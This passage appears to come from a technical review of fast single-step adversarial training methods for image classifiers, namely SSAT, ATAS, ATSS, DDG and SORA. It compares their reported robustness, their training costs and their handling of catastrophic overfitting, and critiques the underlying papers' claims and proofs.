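In practice, Kim and colleagues measured a much smaller increase in training time. Over 200 epochs, RS-FGSM took 3.2 hours, SSAT with three checkpoints took 3.9 and PGD-2 took 4.5. Even with nine checkpoints, SSAT took only 72% longer than RS-FGSM. Checkpoint passes don't need to store values for a backward pass, so the program can run them in larger batches.

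Other papers report both longer and shorter times for SSAT. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, measured 0.61 hours for SSAT with three checkpoints on CIFAR-10, against 0.22 for RS-FGSM and 0.57 for GradAlign. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that SSAT takes 1.03 times as long as plain FGSM on CIFAR-100, but one extra forward pass should add more time than that. The implementations probably differ, so the pass count is the safer guide.

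### Kim, Lee and Lee's own results

Kim and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255 with three seeds. Their main experiments ran for 200 epochs, long enough for RS-FGSM to collapse. In an appendix, they repeat the CIFAR-10 comparison on a 30-epoch schedule. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy against PGD-50-10 at the end of training, in percent.

| Method | Clean, 200 epochs | PGD, 200 epochs | Clean, 30 epochs | PGD, 30 epochs |
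|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 45.5 |
| GradAlign | 83.9 | 31.7 | 82.1 | 46.9 |
| SSAT, 2 checkpoints | 86.8 | 32.5 | 88.8 | 39.1 |
| SSAT, 3 checkpoints | 87.7 | 33.9 | 89.1 | 37.8 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 85.5 | 45.0 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 49.2 |

On the long schedule, SSAT prevented the collapse and scored slightly higher than GradAlign in less than a third of the time. The difference is about one standard deviation of SSAT's results (2.3 points), so it may not be real. Results under AutoAttack were similar, with 32.3% for SSAT with three checkpoints and 30.9% for GradAlign.

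SSAT's accuracy against PGD-7 approached 100% on the training images but was about a third of that on test images. Kim and colleagues present the training result as proof that single-step training can fully defend against multi-step attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy is robust overfitting. It also affected the PGD-trained networks, which is why, under RS-FGSM's long schedule, every method that did not collapse scores lower than it does after 30 epochs.

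On the short schedule of 30 epochs, RS-FGSM did not collapse, and it beat SSAT by more than six points of robust accuracy. SSAT's best robust accuracy in either experiment was 39.1%, well below the 45.5% that RS-FGSM reached in 28 minutes of training. Someone free to choose the schedule would do better to train briefly with RS-FGSM than for 200 epochs with SSAT.

On Tiny ImageNet, after 200 epochs, SSAT with three checkpoints reached 49.6% clean and 7.8% robust accuracy. PGD-2 reached 46.3% clean and 10.3% robust accuracy, and RS-FGSM again ended at zero robust accuracy. The preprint reported 0.1% robust accuracy for GradAlign on this dataset, but that run used the penalty tuned for CIFAR-10. In the later version of the paper, a penalty ten times stronger avoided the collapse.

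One control experiment supports choosing the step length separately for each image. SSAT's average perturbation starts small and grows during training, so the benefit might have come from starting with a weaker attack. To test this, Kim and colleagues set the budget for RS-FGSM in each epoch to SSAT's average perturbation in the same epoch, and catastrophic overfitting still occurred.

Training with the method was also stable at budgets from 5/255 to 8/255, and at 10/255 with five checkpoints. The paper does not test it at 12/255 or 16/255, where preventing a collapse is hardest.

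### What others measured

Huang and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' published code with three checkpoints for 30 epochs to compare it with ATAS, their own method, which gives each training image a separate step size. They used the final network, without early stopping. The table shows clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, for SSAT and RS-FGSM.

| Dataset and budget | Network | SSAT | RS-FGSM |
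|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 88.83 / 37.06 | 83.99 / 42.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet28-10 | 90.40 / 38.82 | 80.21 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | ResNet-18 | 89.08 / 0.03 | 80.78 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 70.81 / 29.81 | 65.50 / 36.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 71.03 / 1.09 | 59.35 / 19.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet28-10 | 75.01 / 0.00 | 51.83 / 0.00 |

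SSAT has higher clean accuracy than RS-FGSM in every row. It is clearly more robust in just one, the wide network on CIFAR-10, where only RS-FGSM collapsed. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, SSAT lost nearly all its robustness, but RS-FGSM did not.

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is well supported. It closely matches the 30-epoch result in Kim and colleagues' appendix, and *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports 90.29% clean and 37.15% AutoAttack accuracy for SSAT on the same dataset and architecture. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) lists the same figures, probably from the same run, for both the best and the last checkpoint. So SSAT did not collapse late in that run, though it was less robust than its competitors.

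The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues describe it as catastrophic overfitting that occurred despite the method's checks at points inside the budget. But they report only final scores for SSAT, so it is unclear whether the network's robustness collapsed suddenly or was never high. Accuracy was 9.79% under PGD-10, 4.80% under PGD-50 and 1.09% under AutoAttack, so the weaker attacks overstated the remaining robustness. Pan and Yao measured 18.83% under AutoAttack in the same setting, but they trained for longer, averaged the weights and kept the best checkpoint.

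The evidence on larger training budgets also conflicts. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that SSAT could benefit from a larger training budget, while FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed. SSAT was still less robust than the paper's own method. Huang and colleagues found that SSAT gave almost no robustness at 12/255 and 16/255. They used three checkpoints at every budget, whereas Kim and colleagues had used five at 10/255, so more checkpoints might have helped.

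### Why the nearest error makes a weak attack

Kim and colleagues first define their goal as finding the fraction k of the perturbation at which the loss is highest, but then search for the smallest k that produces a wrong answer. These two values may be close in a network that is starting to collapse, but they can be far apart in a healthy network because the loss keeps rising after the answer becomes wrong.

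The true label and one rival are tied at the point where the model's answer changes. If those two labels share all the probability, the true label has 50% and the loss is 0.69. At the full distance, the true label might have only 5%, for a loss of 3.0. RS-FGSM would train on the point at the full distance, while SSAT trains on the first checkpoint past the tie. In a healthy network, SSAT therefore uses a weaker attack than RS-FGSM on images that the network still gets wrong under attack, and uses the full perturbation only on images that the network already classifies correctly despite it.

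This also explains the high clean accuracy. The images that are hardest for the network to classify enter training unaltered, as in training without attacks, and many others are altered only slightly. With more checkpoints, the program can find the first error closer to the original image. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose with the number of checkpoints, while robust accuracy showed no clear trend.

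The attack strengthens as the network learns, so SSAT needs long training. Kim and colleagues noted that the average perturbation never reached the full budget on the 30-epoch schedule. Doubling it to 60 epochs raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points with two checkpoints and by 1.7 points with three.

Harder problems should slow this growth, which may be part of the reason for SSAT's poor results on CIFAR-100 and at large budgets. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of PGD-10 training from 80% to 61%, as a stronger training attack usually does. SSAT's clean accuracy rose from 89% to 90%, so the larger budget had evidently not made its training images much harder to classify.

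## ATAS, which gives each training image its own step size

ATAS (Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step size) sets the step size for each image based on the magnitude of its input gradient, which the attack computes anyway. It therefore avoids the several extra forward passes that SSAT needs to choose a perturbation length for each image. Huang and colleagues proposed ATAS after finding that some training images are much more likely than others to cause catastrophic overfitting.

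### Which images bring on a collapse

Longer steps improve robustness until they cause catastrophic overfitting. If only some images trigger it, the training program could shorten the step for those images and keep it long for the rest.

To look for such images, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with a budget of 8/255, a step of 10/255 and 30 epochs, settings that do not cause a collapse. In every epoch they recorded the norm of each image's input gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. They then sorted the images by their average norm over the run. Each of the ten classes made up between 9% and 11% of every tenth of the ranking, so the images were not simply sorted by class.

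They then trained new networks on the lowest or highest 20%, 30% or 40% of the ranking, giving every network the same number of weight updates. With a step of 10/255, none collapsed. As the step grew, the networks trained on high-norm images collapsed first. The pattern was the same with ATTA, a method that starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch. At a budget of 12/255, with steps of 15/255 and 18/255, ATTA collapsed on the high-norm groups but not on the low-norm ones.

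Huang and colleagues also used a step of 14/255 on the full training set to cause catastrophic overfitting, then plotted the loss around the images. The 10% of images with the largest gradients were the first to show the distortion that SSAT was designed to correct. They attribute this to the loss changing quickly around these images, which lets the network lower it at the end of the FGSM step while leaving it high along the way.

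The gradient norm mixes two properties of an image, however. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

input gradient = Jᵀ(p − y)

where p holds the network's class probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J describes how strongly each class score responds to each pixel. The difference p − y shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the correct answer. A large norm can therefore mean that the network is very sensitive to the image's pixels, or just that it gets the image wrong.

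Later evidence suggests that whether the network misclassifies an image affects the risk of collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, split each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger budget on high-confidence images but was much more likely to collapse when it was applied to low-confidence images, most of which the network misclassified. When they split each batch of 128 into 32 groups of four images, raising the budget to 12/255 for a low-confidence group could still cause a collapse.

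Pan followed individual held-out images through a collapse of plain FGSM training. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images had smaller margins, meaning the correct class scored only a little above the next highest. In a second, independently trained network, images lost their robustness in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). This shows which images lose their robustness first, but not that they cause the others to follow. The experiments that change the training images or their budgets give better evidence of a cause.

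Teymourian and colleagues argue instead that a collapse affects images in general rather than a few outliers. SORA, which sets the step size from the curvature of the loss, therefore applies one limit to all images. The two views are partly compatible, because a collapse triggered by a few images can destroy robustness on nearly all of them.

### The algorithm

Between epochs, ATAS stores two things for each image: its latest perturbation, and a moving average v of its squared gradient norm. The perturbation starts as uniform noise within the budget and v starts at zero. Each time an image comes up, the training program takes five steps:

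1. Add the saved perturbation to the image and compute the input gradient there.
2. Replace v with βv + (1 − β) · (gradient norm)², where β = 0.5.
3. Set the step size to α = γ/(c + √v).
4. Starting from the saved perturbation, move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total to the budget.
5. Update the weights on the resulting image and save its perturbation.

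The ratio γ/c is the longest possible step, and c is the value of √v at which the step falls to half of that. Huang and colleagues set γ/c to 16/255, and c to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With these settings, an image with √v = 0 gets a step of 16/255, one with √v = 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with √v = 0.03 gets 4/255. On ImageNet they raised c to 0.1, because gradient norms grow with the number of pixels.

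Since v starts at zero, steps are a little too long at first. For example, an image with a constant gradient norm of 0.03 gets a step of 5.1 in the first epoch, which then falls towards 4. After this warm-up, the average norms of the high, middle and low groups stayed fairly steady through training, so the ranking seems to reflect the images more than the stage of training.

Saving the perturbation between epochs prevents short steps from making the attack too weak. Suppose the random noise at one pixel is −6, the gradient's sign is positive and the step is 4. RS-FGSM, which draws fresh noise in every epoch, would leave the perturbation at −2, so the pixel would still be below its original value when the attack should raise it. A saved perturbation would move from −6 to −2, 2, 6 and finally 8, the edge of the budget, over four epochs if the sign stayed the same.

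ATAS takes its handling of saved perturbations from ATTA. It applies the same flips and crops to each perturbation as to its image, and it resets all perturbations every few epochs. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrank each perturbation from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32 for storage, which reduced the memory needed by a factor of 49, and enlarged it again before use.

The step-size rule adds almost no computation or memory. The attack has already computed the gradient, so the program only has to sum its squared entries and store one more number per image. On a ResNet-18, ATAS and ATTA both took 0.30 hours, compared with 0.22 for RS-FGSM, so the extra time probably comes from handling the saved perturbations. On the larger WideResNet28-10, all three took between 1.6 and 1.7 hours.

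### What the convergence theorem proves

Huang and colleagues also proved a bound on how quickly a variant of ATAS converges. In this variant, pixels move along the gradient instead of its sign, and v never decreases. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the network's weights and concave in each image's pixels. Under these assumptions, the gap between the worst-case loss of the averaged weights and the best achievable value shrinks like 1/√T after T updates.

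They proved a similar bound for fixed steps, and the important difference is in one term. Write Gᵢ for the largest gradient norm that image i can have, and n for the number of images. Apart from a common factor, the terms are

fixed step: √( (G₁² + … + Gₙ²)/n )

adaptive step: (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n ÷ (1 − β)^(1/4)

The first is the root mean square of the gradient norms, which is never below their mean and is well above it when a few images have very large gradients. Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive version always converges faster.

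That conclusion rests on an error. With β = 0.5, dividing by (1 − β)^(1/4) makes the adaptive term 19% larger, but the paper's formula for the ratio of the two terms treats this factor as if it made the adaptive term smaller. Correcting this lowers the reported ratio for a ResNet-18 at 8/255 from 1.4 to about 1.0, so the two bounds are about equal in that case. The adaptive bound is lower only when the norms are more unequal than they are there.

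The theorem's assumptions also do not hold for neural networks, whose loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the pixels. The theorem covers the speed of convergence and does not address collapse. The case for ATAS therefore depends on its experiments, in which its final training loss under PGD-10 was lower than ATTA's by 0.05 at 8/255 and by 0.12 at 16/255.

### Results

The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack, from the experiments in which Huang and colleagues also tested SSAT. Training on ImageNet lasted 90 epochs instead of 30. A dash marks a method they could not run for lack of memory or computing time.

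| Dataset and budget | Network | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | ATTA | ATAS | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 42.95 | 43.44 | 42.51 | 45.38 | 45.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet28-10 | 0.00 | 39.44 | 46.84 | 48.72 | 51.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 18.92 | 17.02 | 21.09 | 23.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | WideResNet28-10 | 0.00 | 11.44 | 19.11 | 22.58 | 27.24 |
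| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 19.73 | 19.42 | 21.03 | 22.62 | 23.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet28-10 | 0.00 | 20.74 | 24.42 | 25.03 | 27.11 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.00 | – | 29.46 | 30.07 | – |

ATAS never collapsed, and it beat the other single-step methods in every row. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, it came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 and took about a quarter of the time to train. PGD-10's lead was larger on the wide network, at 2.6 points for 8/255 and 4.7 for 16/255. ATAS had lower clean accuracy than RS-FGSM (81.2% against 84.0% on a ResNet-18 at 8/255), but slightly higher than PGD-10 (80.1%).

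The settings do not need careful tuning. Changing γ/c from 12/255 to 20/255 moved AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.7 points at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The paper does not report how much results vary across random seeds, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues did not compare ATAS with N-FGSM. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 12/255, they reported 30.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for ATAS, and de Jorge and colleagues reported 30.5% for N-FGSM. The two papers' GradAlign results in that setting are also close, at 28.6% and 28.7%, so the comparison is probably fair. ATAS seems to be about as good as N-FGSM there, but it must store a perturbation for every training image.

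### How much the step size contributes

ATTA reuses perturbations as ATAS does but gives every image the same step size, 4/255 in these experiments. ATTA did not collapse in any of the 16 combinations of dataset, budget and network that Huang and colleagues tested. In the most striking case, the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RS-FGSM scored zero, ATTA scored 46.84%, and ATAS scored only 1.9 points more than ATTA.

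ATAS beat ATTA in all 16 combinations, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues treat this as a test of the adaptive step because the methods differ only in step size. But ATAS's steps are longer on average, at 9.3/255 in one run, and ATTA also improved with longer steps until it collapsed. So some of the gain may come from longer steps rather than from adapting the step to each image.

Two other experiments separate these effects better. In the first, ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255, while ATAS did not collapse with a longer average step of 9.3/255. In the second, Huang and colleagues used the adaptive rule on the WideResNet with fresh random noise instead of saved perturbations. RS-FGSM collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255, but the adaptive version did not, even though its steps averaged 10.8/255.

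The rule therefore allows longer steps on average, which is good evidence that it matters which images get them. A control that assigned the same mix of step sizes to images at random would strengthen that evidence, because varying the step size might help by itself.

A later test of ATAS was much less favourable. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs with each of six single-step methods. ATAS had the highest clean accuracy, 83.8%, but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, 41.0%, compared with 42.6% for RS-FGSM. ATAS was again the least robust with VGG19.

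High clean accuracy with low robustness suggests that the training attack was too weak. Zhao, Ding and colleagues say that random noise in ATAS often cancels part of the gradient step. This fits the version with fresh noise better than the one with saved perturbations, so they may have run the fresh-noise version, which is weaker. They also started with a learning rate of 0.01, while Huang and colleagues had used 0.1 for ATAS. Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include ATAS, so it doesn't show which result is more typical.

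### ATSS, which compares the noise with the gradient

Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran that test to evaluate their own method, ATSS, which also gives each image its own step size. They designed it to correct a weakness of RS-FGSM, whose noise and clipping shorten the average perturbation. Against a network trained with a multi-step method, FGSM succeeded on 48.5% of images, while RS-FGSM succeeded on 42.4% with a step size of 8/255 and 45.1% with 10/255.

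Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start works because of this shortening. If they are right, a method that restores the lost length could also bring back catastrophic overfitting.

ATSS adds uniform noise within the budget, computes the gradient's sign there, and measures how similar the two are. The similarity score s is the sum of two parts: the cosine between the noise and the sign vector, and the negative of the Euclidean distance between them. ATSS standardises each part to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The step is then

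α = (1 − βs) · α₀

with α₀ = 10/255 and β = 0.04, which is unrelated to the β in ATAS. When the noise points away from the gradient's direction, s is negative and the step gets longer. ATSS does not clip the result. A score of −2 gives a step of 10.8/255 and a score of +2 gives 9.2/255.

With β = 0, every image would get the same step, and ATSS would be N-FGSM with k = ε and α = 1.25ε. The similarity term changes this less than the description suggests, because random noise over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine typically differs from zero by about 0.02. The two parts of the score are therefore nearly the same measurement, so s has a standard deviation of about 2, and most steps fall within 8% of α₀.

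Even that small correction is too large for its purpose. Averaged over the pixels, the noise typically moves an image by about 0.08/255 along or against the gradient's direction, but ATSS changes the step by about 0.8/255 in response, ten times as much. The noise is also new in every epoch, so ATSS in effect varies an image's step almost at random from one epoch to the next, while ATAS keeps giving a difficult image short steps.

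The reported results are still good. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results (in percent) at 8/255 with a ResNet-18, and the training time in minutes.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 82.33 | 45.22 | 42.60 | 21 |
| N-FGSM | 80.27 | 46.50 | 43.33 | 21 |
| ATAS | 83.81 | 43.62 | 40.98 | 23 |
| ATSS | 81.78 | 47.91 | 44.65 | 22 |
| PGD-10 | 80.22 | 48.55 | 45.61 | 103 |

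ATSS was also the most robust single-step method on VGG19 under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet under PGD-10, though it led N-FGSM by less than a point each time. It did not collapse in runs of 100 epochs. But all these tests used a budget of 8/255, and RS-FGSM did not collapse at that budget in the 60-epoch comparison either. The tests therefore do not show whether ATSS would avoid collapse at 12/255 or 16/255.

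Setting β to zero lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 48.5% to 46.6%. Accuracy was 47.8% with β = 0.02 and 47.6% with β = 0.06. The similarity rule seems to help, but the paper reports neither variation across seeds nor a comparison with random step-size changes of the same magnitude.

ATSS can also collapse. With β = 0.20, its PGD-10 accuracy was 0.7%. At that setting, the standard deviation of the step would be about 4/255, so many images would get steps above 12/255. Raising α₀ to 12/255 at the default β gave an accuracy of 0.01%. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, N-FGSM with equally wide noise collapsed at the same step size, which is 1.5 times the budget. The similarity rule therefore does not seem to allow much longer steps than leaving out the clipping does.

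### DDG, which changes the budget for each image

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used their confidence experiments to design Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), which varies the budget for each image instead of the step size. In the finer experiment with 32 groups, lowering the budget to 4/255 for only the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and PGD accuracy by 0.5 points. Their explanation is that a strong attack on an image the network already misclassifies trains it to rely on features of the perturbation.

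DDG ranks the images in each batch by confidence and sets the budget of the image with rank r to

8/255 + (2/255) · [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

for a batch of 128. The function tanh changes quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, so the formula has almost no effect on the middle of the ranking. About eight images at one end get 4/255, about eight at the other get 12/255, and the rest keep the usual 8/255. The text gives the larger budgets to confident images, but it also ranks images from most to least confident, which would do the opposite. Ranking them from least to most confident gives the intended behaviour.

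The gradient step is always at least 8/255, so the smaller perturbations for low-confidence images come from clipping. DDG also changes the training labels when the network is wrong, and it adds a penalty to the loss.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.3% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 55.4% for TDAT, the earlier single-step method it builds on. Both reached 48.1% under AutoAttack, so the stronger test does not confirm the gain. Removing the per-image budgets from DDG lowered clean accuracy by about one point. PGD-10 accuracy fell by 0.9 points at the best checkpoint but barely changed at the end of training. DDG did not collapse without the budgets, so in the full method they mainly help clean accuracy.

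## SORA, which sets the step size from the curvature of the loss

SORA (Second-Order Adaptive) sets the step size according to how much the input gradient changes during the attack step, whereas ATAS uses only the size of the gradient at the start. When the gradient barely changes, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is reliable, but when it changes a lot, the loss is curved and a long step can overshoot the worst perturbation. Teymourian and colleagues presented SORA at ICML 2026, along with a warning signal for collapse that takes almost no extra computation.

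### Robust at one distance and fragile at another

SORA started from the observation that a collapsed network's accuracy rises and falls as the FGSM step gets longer. The table gives percent accuracy at several attack budgets for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one that collapsed during plain FGSM training and one trained with SORA.

| Attack budget | Collapsed, FGSM | Collapsed, PGD | SORA, FGSM | SORA, PGD |
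|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 51.8 | 44.0 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.4 | 28.5 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 14.2 |

The SORA network's accuracy falls steadily as the attack grows. The collapsed network is far more accurate against a step of 5/255 than against one of 3/255. Its accuracy is also uneven when the pixels move against the gradient's sign, with high accuracy at a distance of 2/255 and a sharp drop at 6/255.

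Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, after the symbol for the budget. Training with a larger budget moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to longer steps, and a smaller budget made the peak sharper. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, their plots of the loss show a bump close to the original image and a flat stretch beyond it in the FGSM direction. For networks trained without attacks, the loss had no consistent shape.

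Kim and colleagues had described much the same pattern, which they called decision boundary distortion. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a version of it even earlier, finding that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. It recommended drawing a random budget for each training image.

Teymourian and colleagues similarly argue that training perturbations should vary in length and direction, because a fixed and fairly large perturbation lets the network lower the loss only in the narrow regions where the perturbed training images land.

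The pattern is clear, but earlier experiments weaken this explanation of its cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training still worked when every perturbation had the same length, so variation is not necessary to prevent collapse. It is not sufficient either, because RS-FGSM collapses at larger budgets even though its perturbations vary. Variation may still help a single-step attack.

### PertAlign, a warning signal from gradients already computed

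To measure the curvature that the attack meets, Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients at the two ends of the attack step:

PertAlign = cos( input gradient at x + η, input gradient at x + η + δ )

Here η is the random noise and δ is the gradient step. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way at both ends. A value near 0 means the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so a second attack step would go in a very different direction from the first.

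The measurement adds almost no computation, and training with PertAlign needs no more passes than plain FGSM. The attack already computes the gradient at x + η. The weight update already runs a backward pass on the attacked image, and continuing that pass through one more layer, back to the pixels, gives the other gradient.

GradAlign's penalty uses a similar cosine, measured between an image and a random point nearby, whereas PertAlign only monitors training. In a healthy network, PertAlign is usually lower than GradAlign's cosine, because the loss curves more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. After a collapse, the gap disappears, which suggests that the loss has become highly curved in almost every direction.

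For short steps, the link to curvature is

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h‖²

where α is the step size. To get h, multiply the matrix of the loss's second derivatives by the step's direction, divide by the length of the gradient, and keep only the part perpendicular to the gradient. With the same curvature, doubling the step quadruples the drop in PertAlign.

Teymourian and colleagues tested the signal in a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10. PertAlign began to fall around batch 3775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3825. The signal therefore gave about 50 batches of warning, or an eighth of an epoch at the usual batch size of 128. A program that reads the signal at every batch could respond in that time, but a check at the end of each epoch would be too infrequent.

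Teymourian and colleagues tracked four other signals in the same run. GradAlign's cosine began to fall at about the same time as PertAlign, and ELLE, a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points, began to rise. The other two signals changed only after the accuracies had separated. These were the share of images for which the attack lowers the loss and the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. PertAlign's advantage over GradAlign and ELLE in this run was that it needed no extra passes, although Teymourian and colleagues say it gives an earlier warning than existing measures.

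The SORA paper's traces from other datasets, networks and training methods also show PertAlign dropping when PGD accuracy drops. In one run, PertAlign fell as the network collapsed, recovered as the network regained its robustness, and fell again when it collapsed a second time. The paper does not give a threshold for raising an alarm or a count of false alarms. A single threshold might not suit every network, because PertAlign can fall to about 0.7 in a ResNet but stayed close to 1 in the paper's vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

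### Deriving the step size

SORA uses the same two gradients to estimate how far away the loss peaks. Let g be the input gradient at the noisy image, p its sign at each pixel, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic, then after a step of length α in the direction p it is

L(α) = L(0) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) · pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When the loss bends downwards, pᵀHp is negative and the loss peaks at

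α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp

Computing H directly would take far too long, but the gradient g′ at the end of the step contains the information needed. For a quadratic loss, g′ = g + αHp, so pᵀHp = (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Substituting this gives

α* = α/(1 − v), where v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁

The ratio v is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by its slope at the start. Suppose a step of 8/255 ends where the slope is half its starting value, so that v = 0.5. The slope will reach zero after another 8/255, at 16/255, which is where the formula puts the peak. If v = 0, the step ended exactly at the peak, and if v = −1, it went twice as far as the peak. If v is 1 or more, the loss is not flattening and has no peak ahead, so the best choice is the longest step allowed.

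Teymourian and colleagues make two changes to this formula for training. They cap the step, because a quadratic approximation becomes unreliable over long distances, and they replace the α in the numerator with a constant α₀:

α* = min( α_max, α₀/(1 − v) )

The default α₀ is 0.02 (5.1/255), and the default cap is twice the budget, or 16/255. The step limit is therefore about 5/255 when v = 0 and about 10/255 when v = 0.5. The cap applies when v is above about 0.68.

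Teymourian and colleagues say that the constant numerator does not affect the validity of the derivation if α₀ is small, but it does change the step size that the formula gives. Suppose the loss peaks at 8/255. After a step of 4/255, v is 0.5, and the original formula gives 8/255 while the practical one gives 10/255. After a step of 16/255, v is −1, and the original formula still gives 8/255 but the practical one gives less than 3/255. The practical rule shortens steps when the loss is curved, as it should, but it gives the distance to the peak only if the previous step had length α₀.

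The rule depends on v, not directly on PertAlign. If the gradient shrinks to half its size without changing direction, PertAlign stays at 1 while v falls to 0.5. Teymourian and colleagues simplify this in their conference slides, where they say that SORA lengthens the step when PertAlign is high and shortens it when PertAlign is low. PertAlign does enter the formula in a variant for attacks that limit a perturbation's Euclidean length, where v equals PertAlign times the ratio of the two gradients' lengths.

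### The algorithm

Training starts with v = 0.99, so the first steps are at the cap. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Add uniform noise within the budget to each image and compute the input gradient g.
2. For every pixel value, draw a separate step size uniformly between 0 and α*.
3. Move each pixel value by its own step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip the result to the valid range of pixel values, but not to the budget.
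4. Run the forward and backward passes on the attacked images, update the weights, and keep the input gradient g′.
5. Replace v with 0.95v + 0.05 · pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, and use it to set α* for later batches.

SORA does not clip the perturbation to the budget, so the noise can move a pixel by up to 8/255 and the step can add up to another 16/255. The largest possible change is 24/255, the same as in N-FGSM. SORA caps the step at twice the budget because the random draw halves the average step, which is 8/255 at the cap.

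The step limit for each batch comes from earlier batches, because the program can compute g′ only after attacking the current images. Using the current batch's curvature would require extra passes through the network. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the delay does little harm, since the weights change only slightly between updates and all batches come from the same dataset. The published pseudocode sets the next α* just before it updates v, which delays each measurement by one more batch. This extra delay hardly matters, because v is a running average over roughly the last 20 batches.

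The average still reacts quickly enough to be useful. If the slope ratio suddenly fell from 1 to 0 and stayed there, v would drop below 0.68 after eight batches, and the step limit would fall to 10/255 after fourteen. In the collapse that Pan shows in close-up, accuracy took 75 batches to fall.

The constant numerator keeps the average step well short of the peak when the peak is far away. If the loss stayed quadratic with its peak at 8/255, the limit would settle at about 9/255 and the average step would be 4.5/255, only a little over half the distance to the peak.

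Because SORA applies one limit to all images, it needs no stored data for each of them, unlike ATAS.

### The ablation on PathMNIST

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA's components on PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They chose it because single-step training collapses there more easily than on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent for a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255.

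| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69 | 57.51 | 45.56 |
| Without the random draw | 85.67 | 58.89 | 45.35 |
| "Clamping step-size" | 86.82 | 52.02 | 34.08 |
| Without the adaptive step | 89.93 | 28.30 | 17.23 |

The adaptive step makes by far the largest difference. Removing it costs 28 points of PGD-10 accuracy.

Removing the random draw lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. This is too small to count as an effect, since full SORA averaged 43.6% over three seeds in the same setting, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Teymourian and colleagues nonetheless cite the ablation as evidence that varying the step size improves robustness.

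The draw might do so little because each pixel value has its own random step, and the differences average out over the thousands of values in an image. With a limit of 16/255, the average step over a CIFAR-10 image is 8/255, and it varies by only about 0.1/255 between images. The draw changes the perturbation's direction, but it barely changes how far the image moves along the FGSM direction, where epsilon overfitting occurs. Drawing one random length per image, as *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* recommends, would vary that distance much more.

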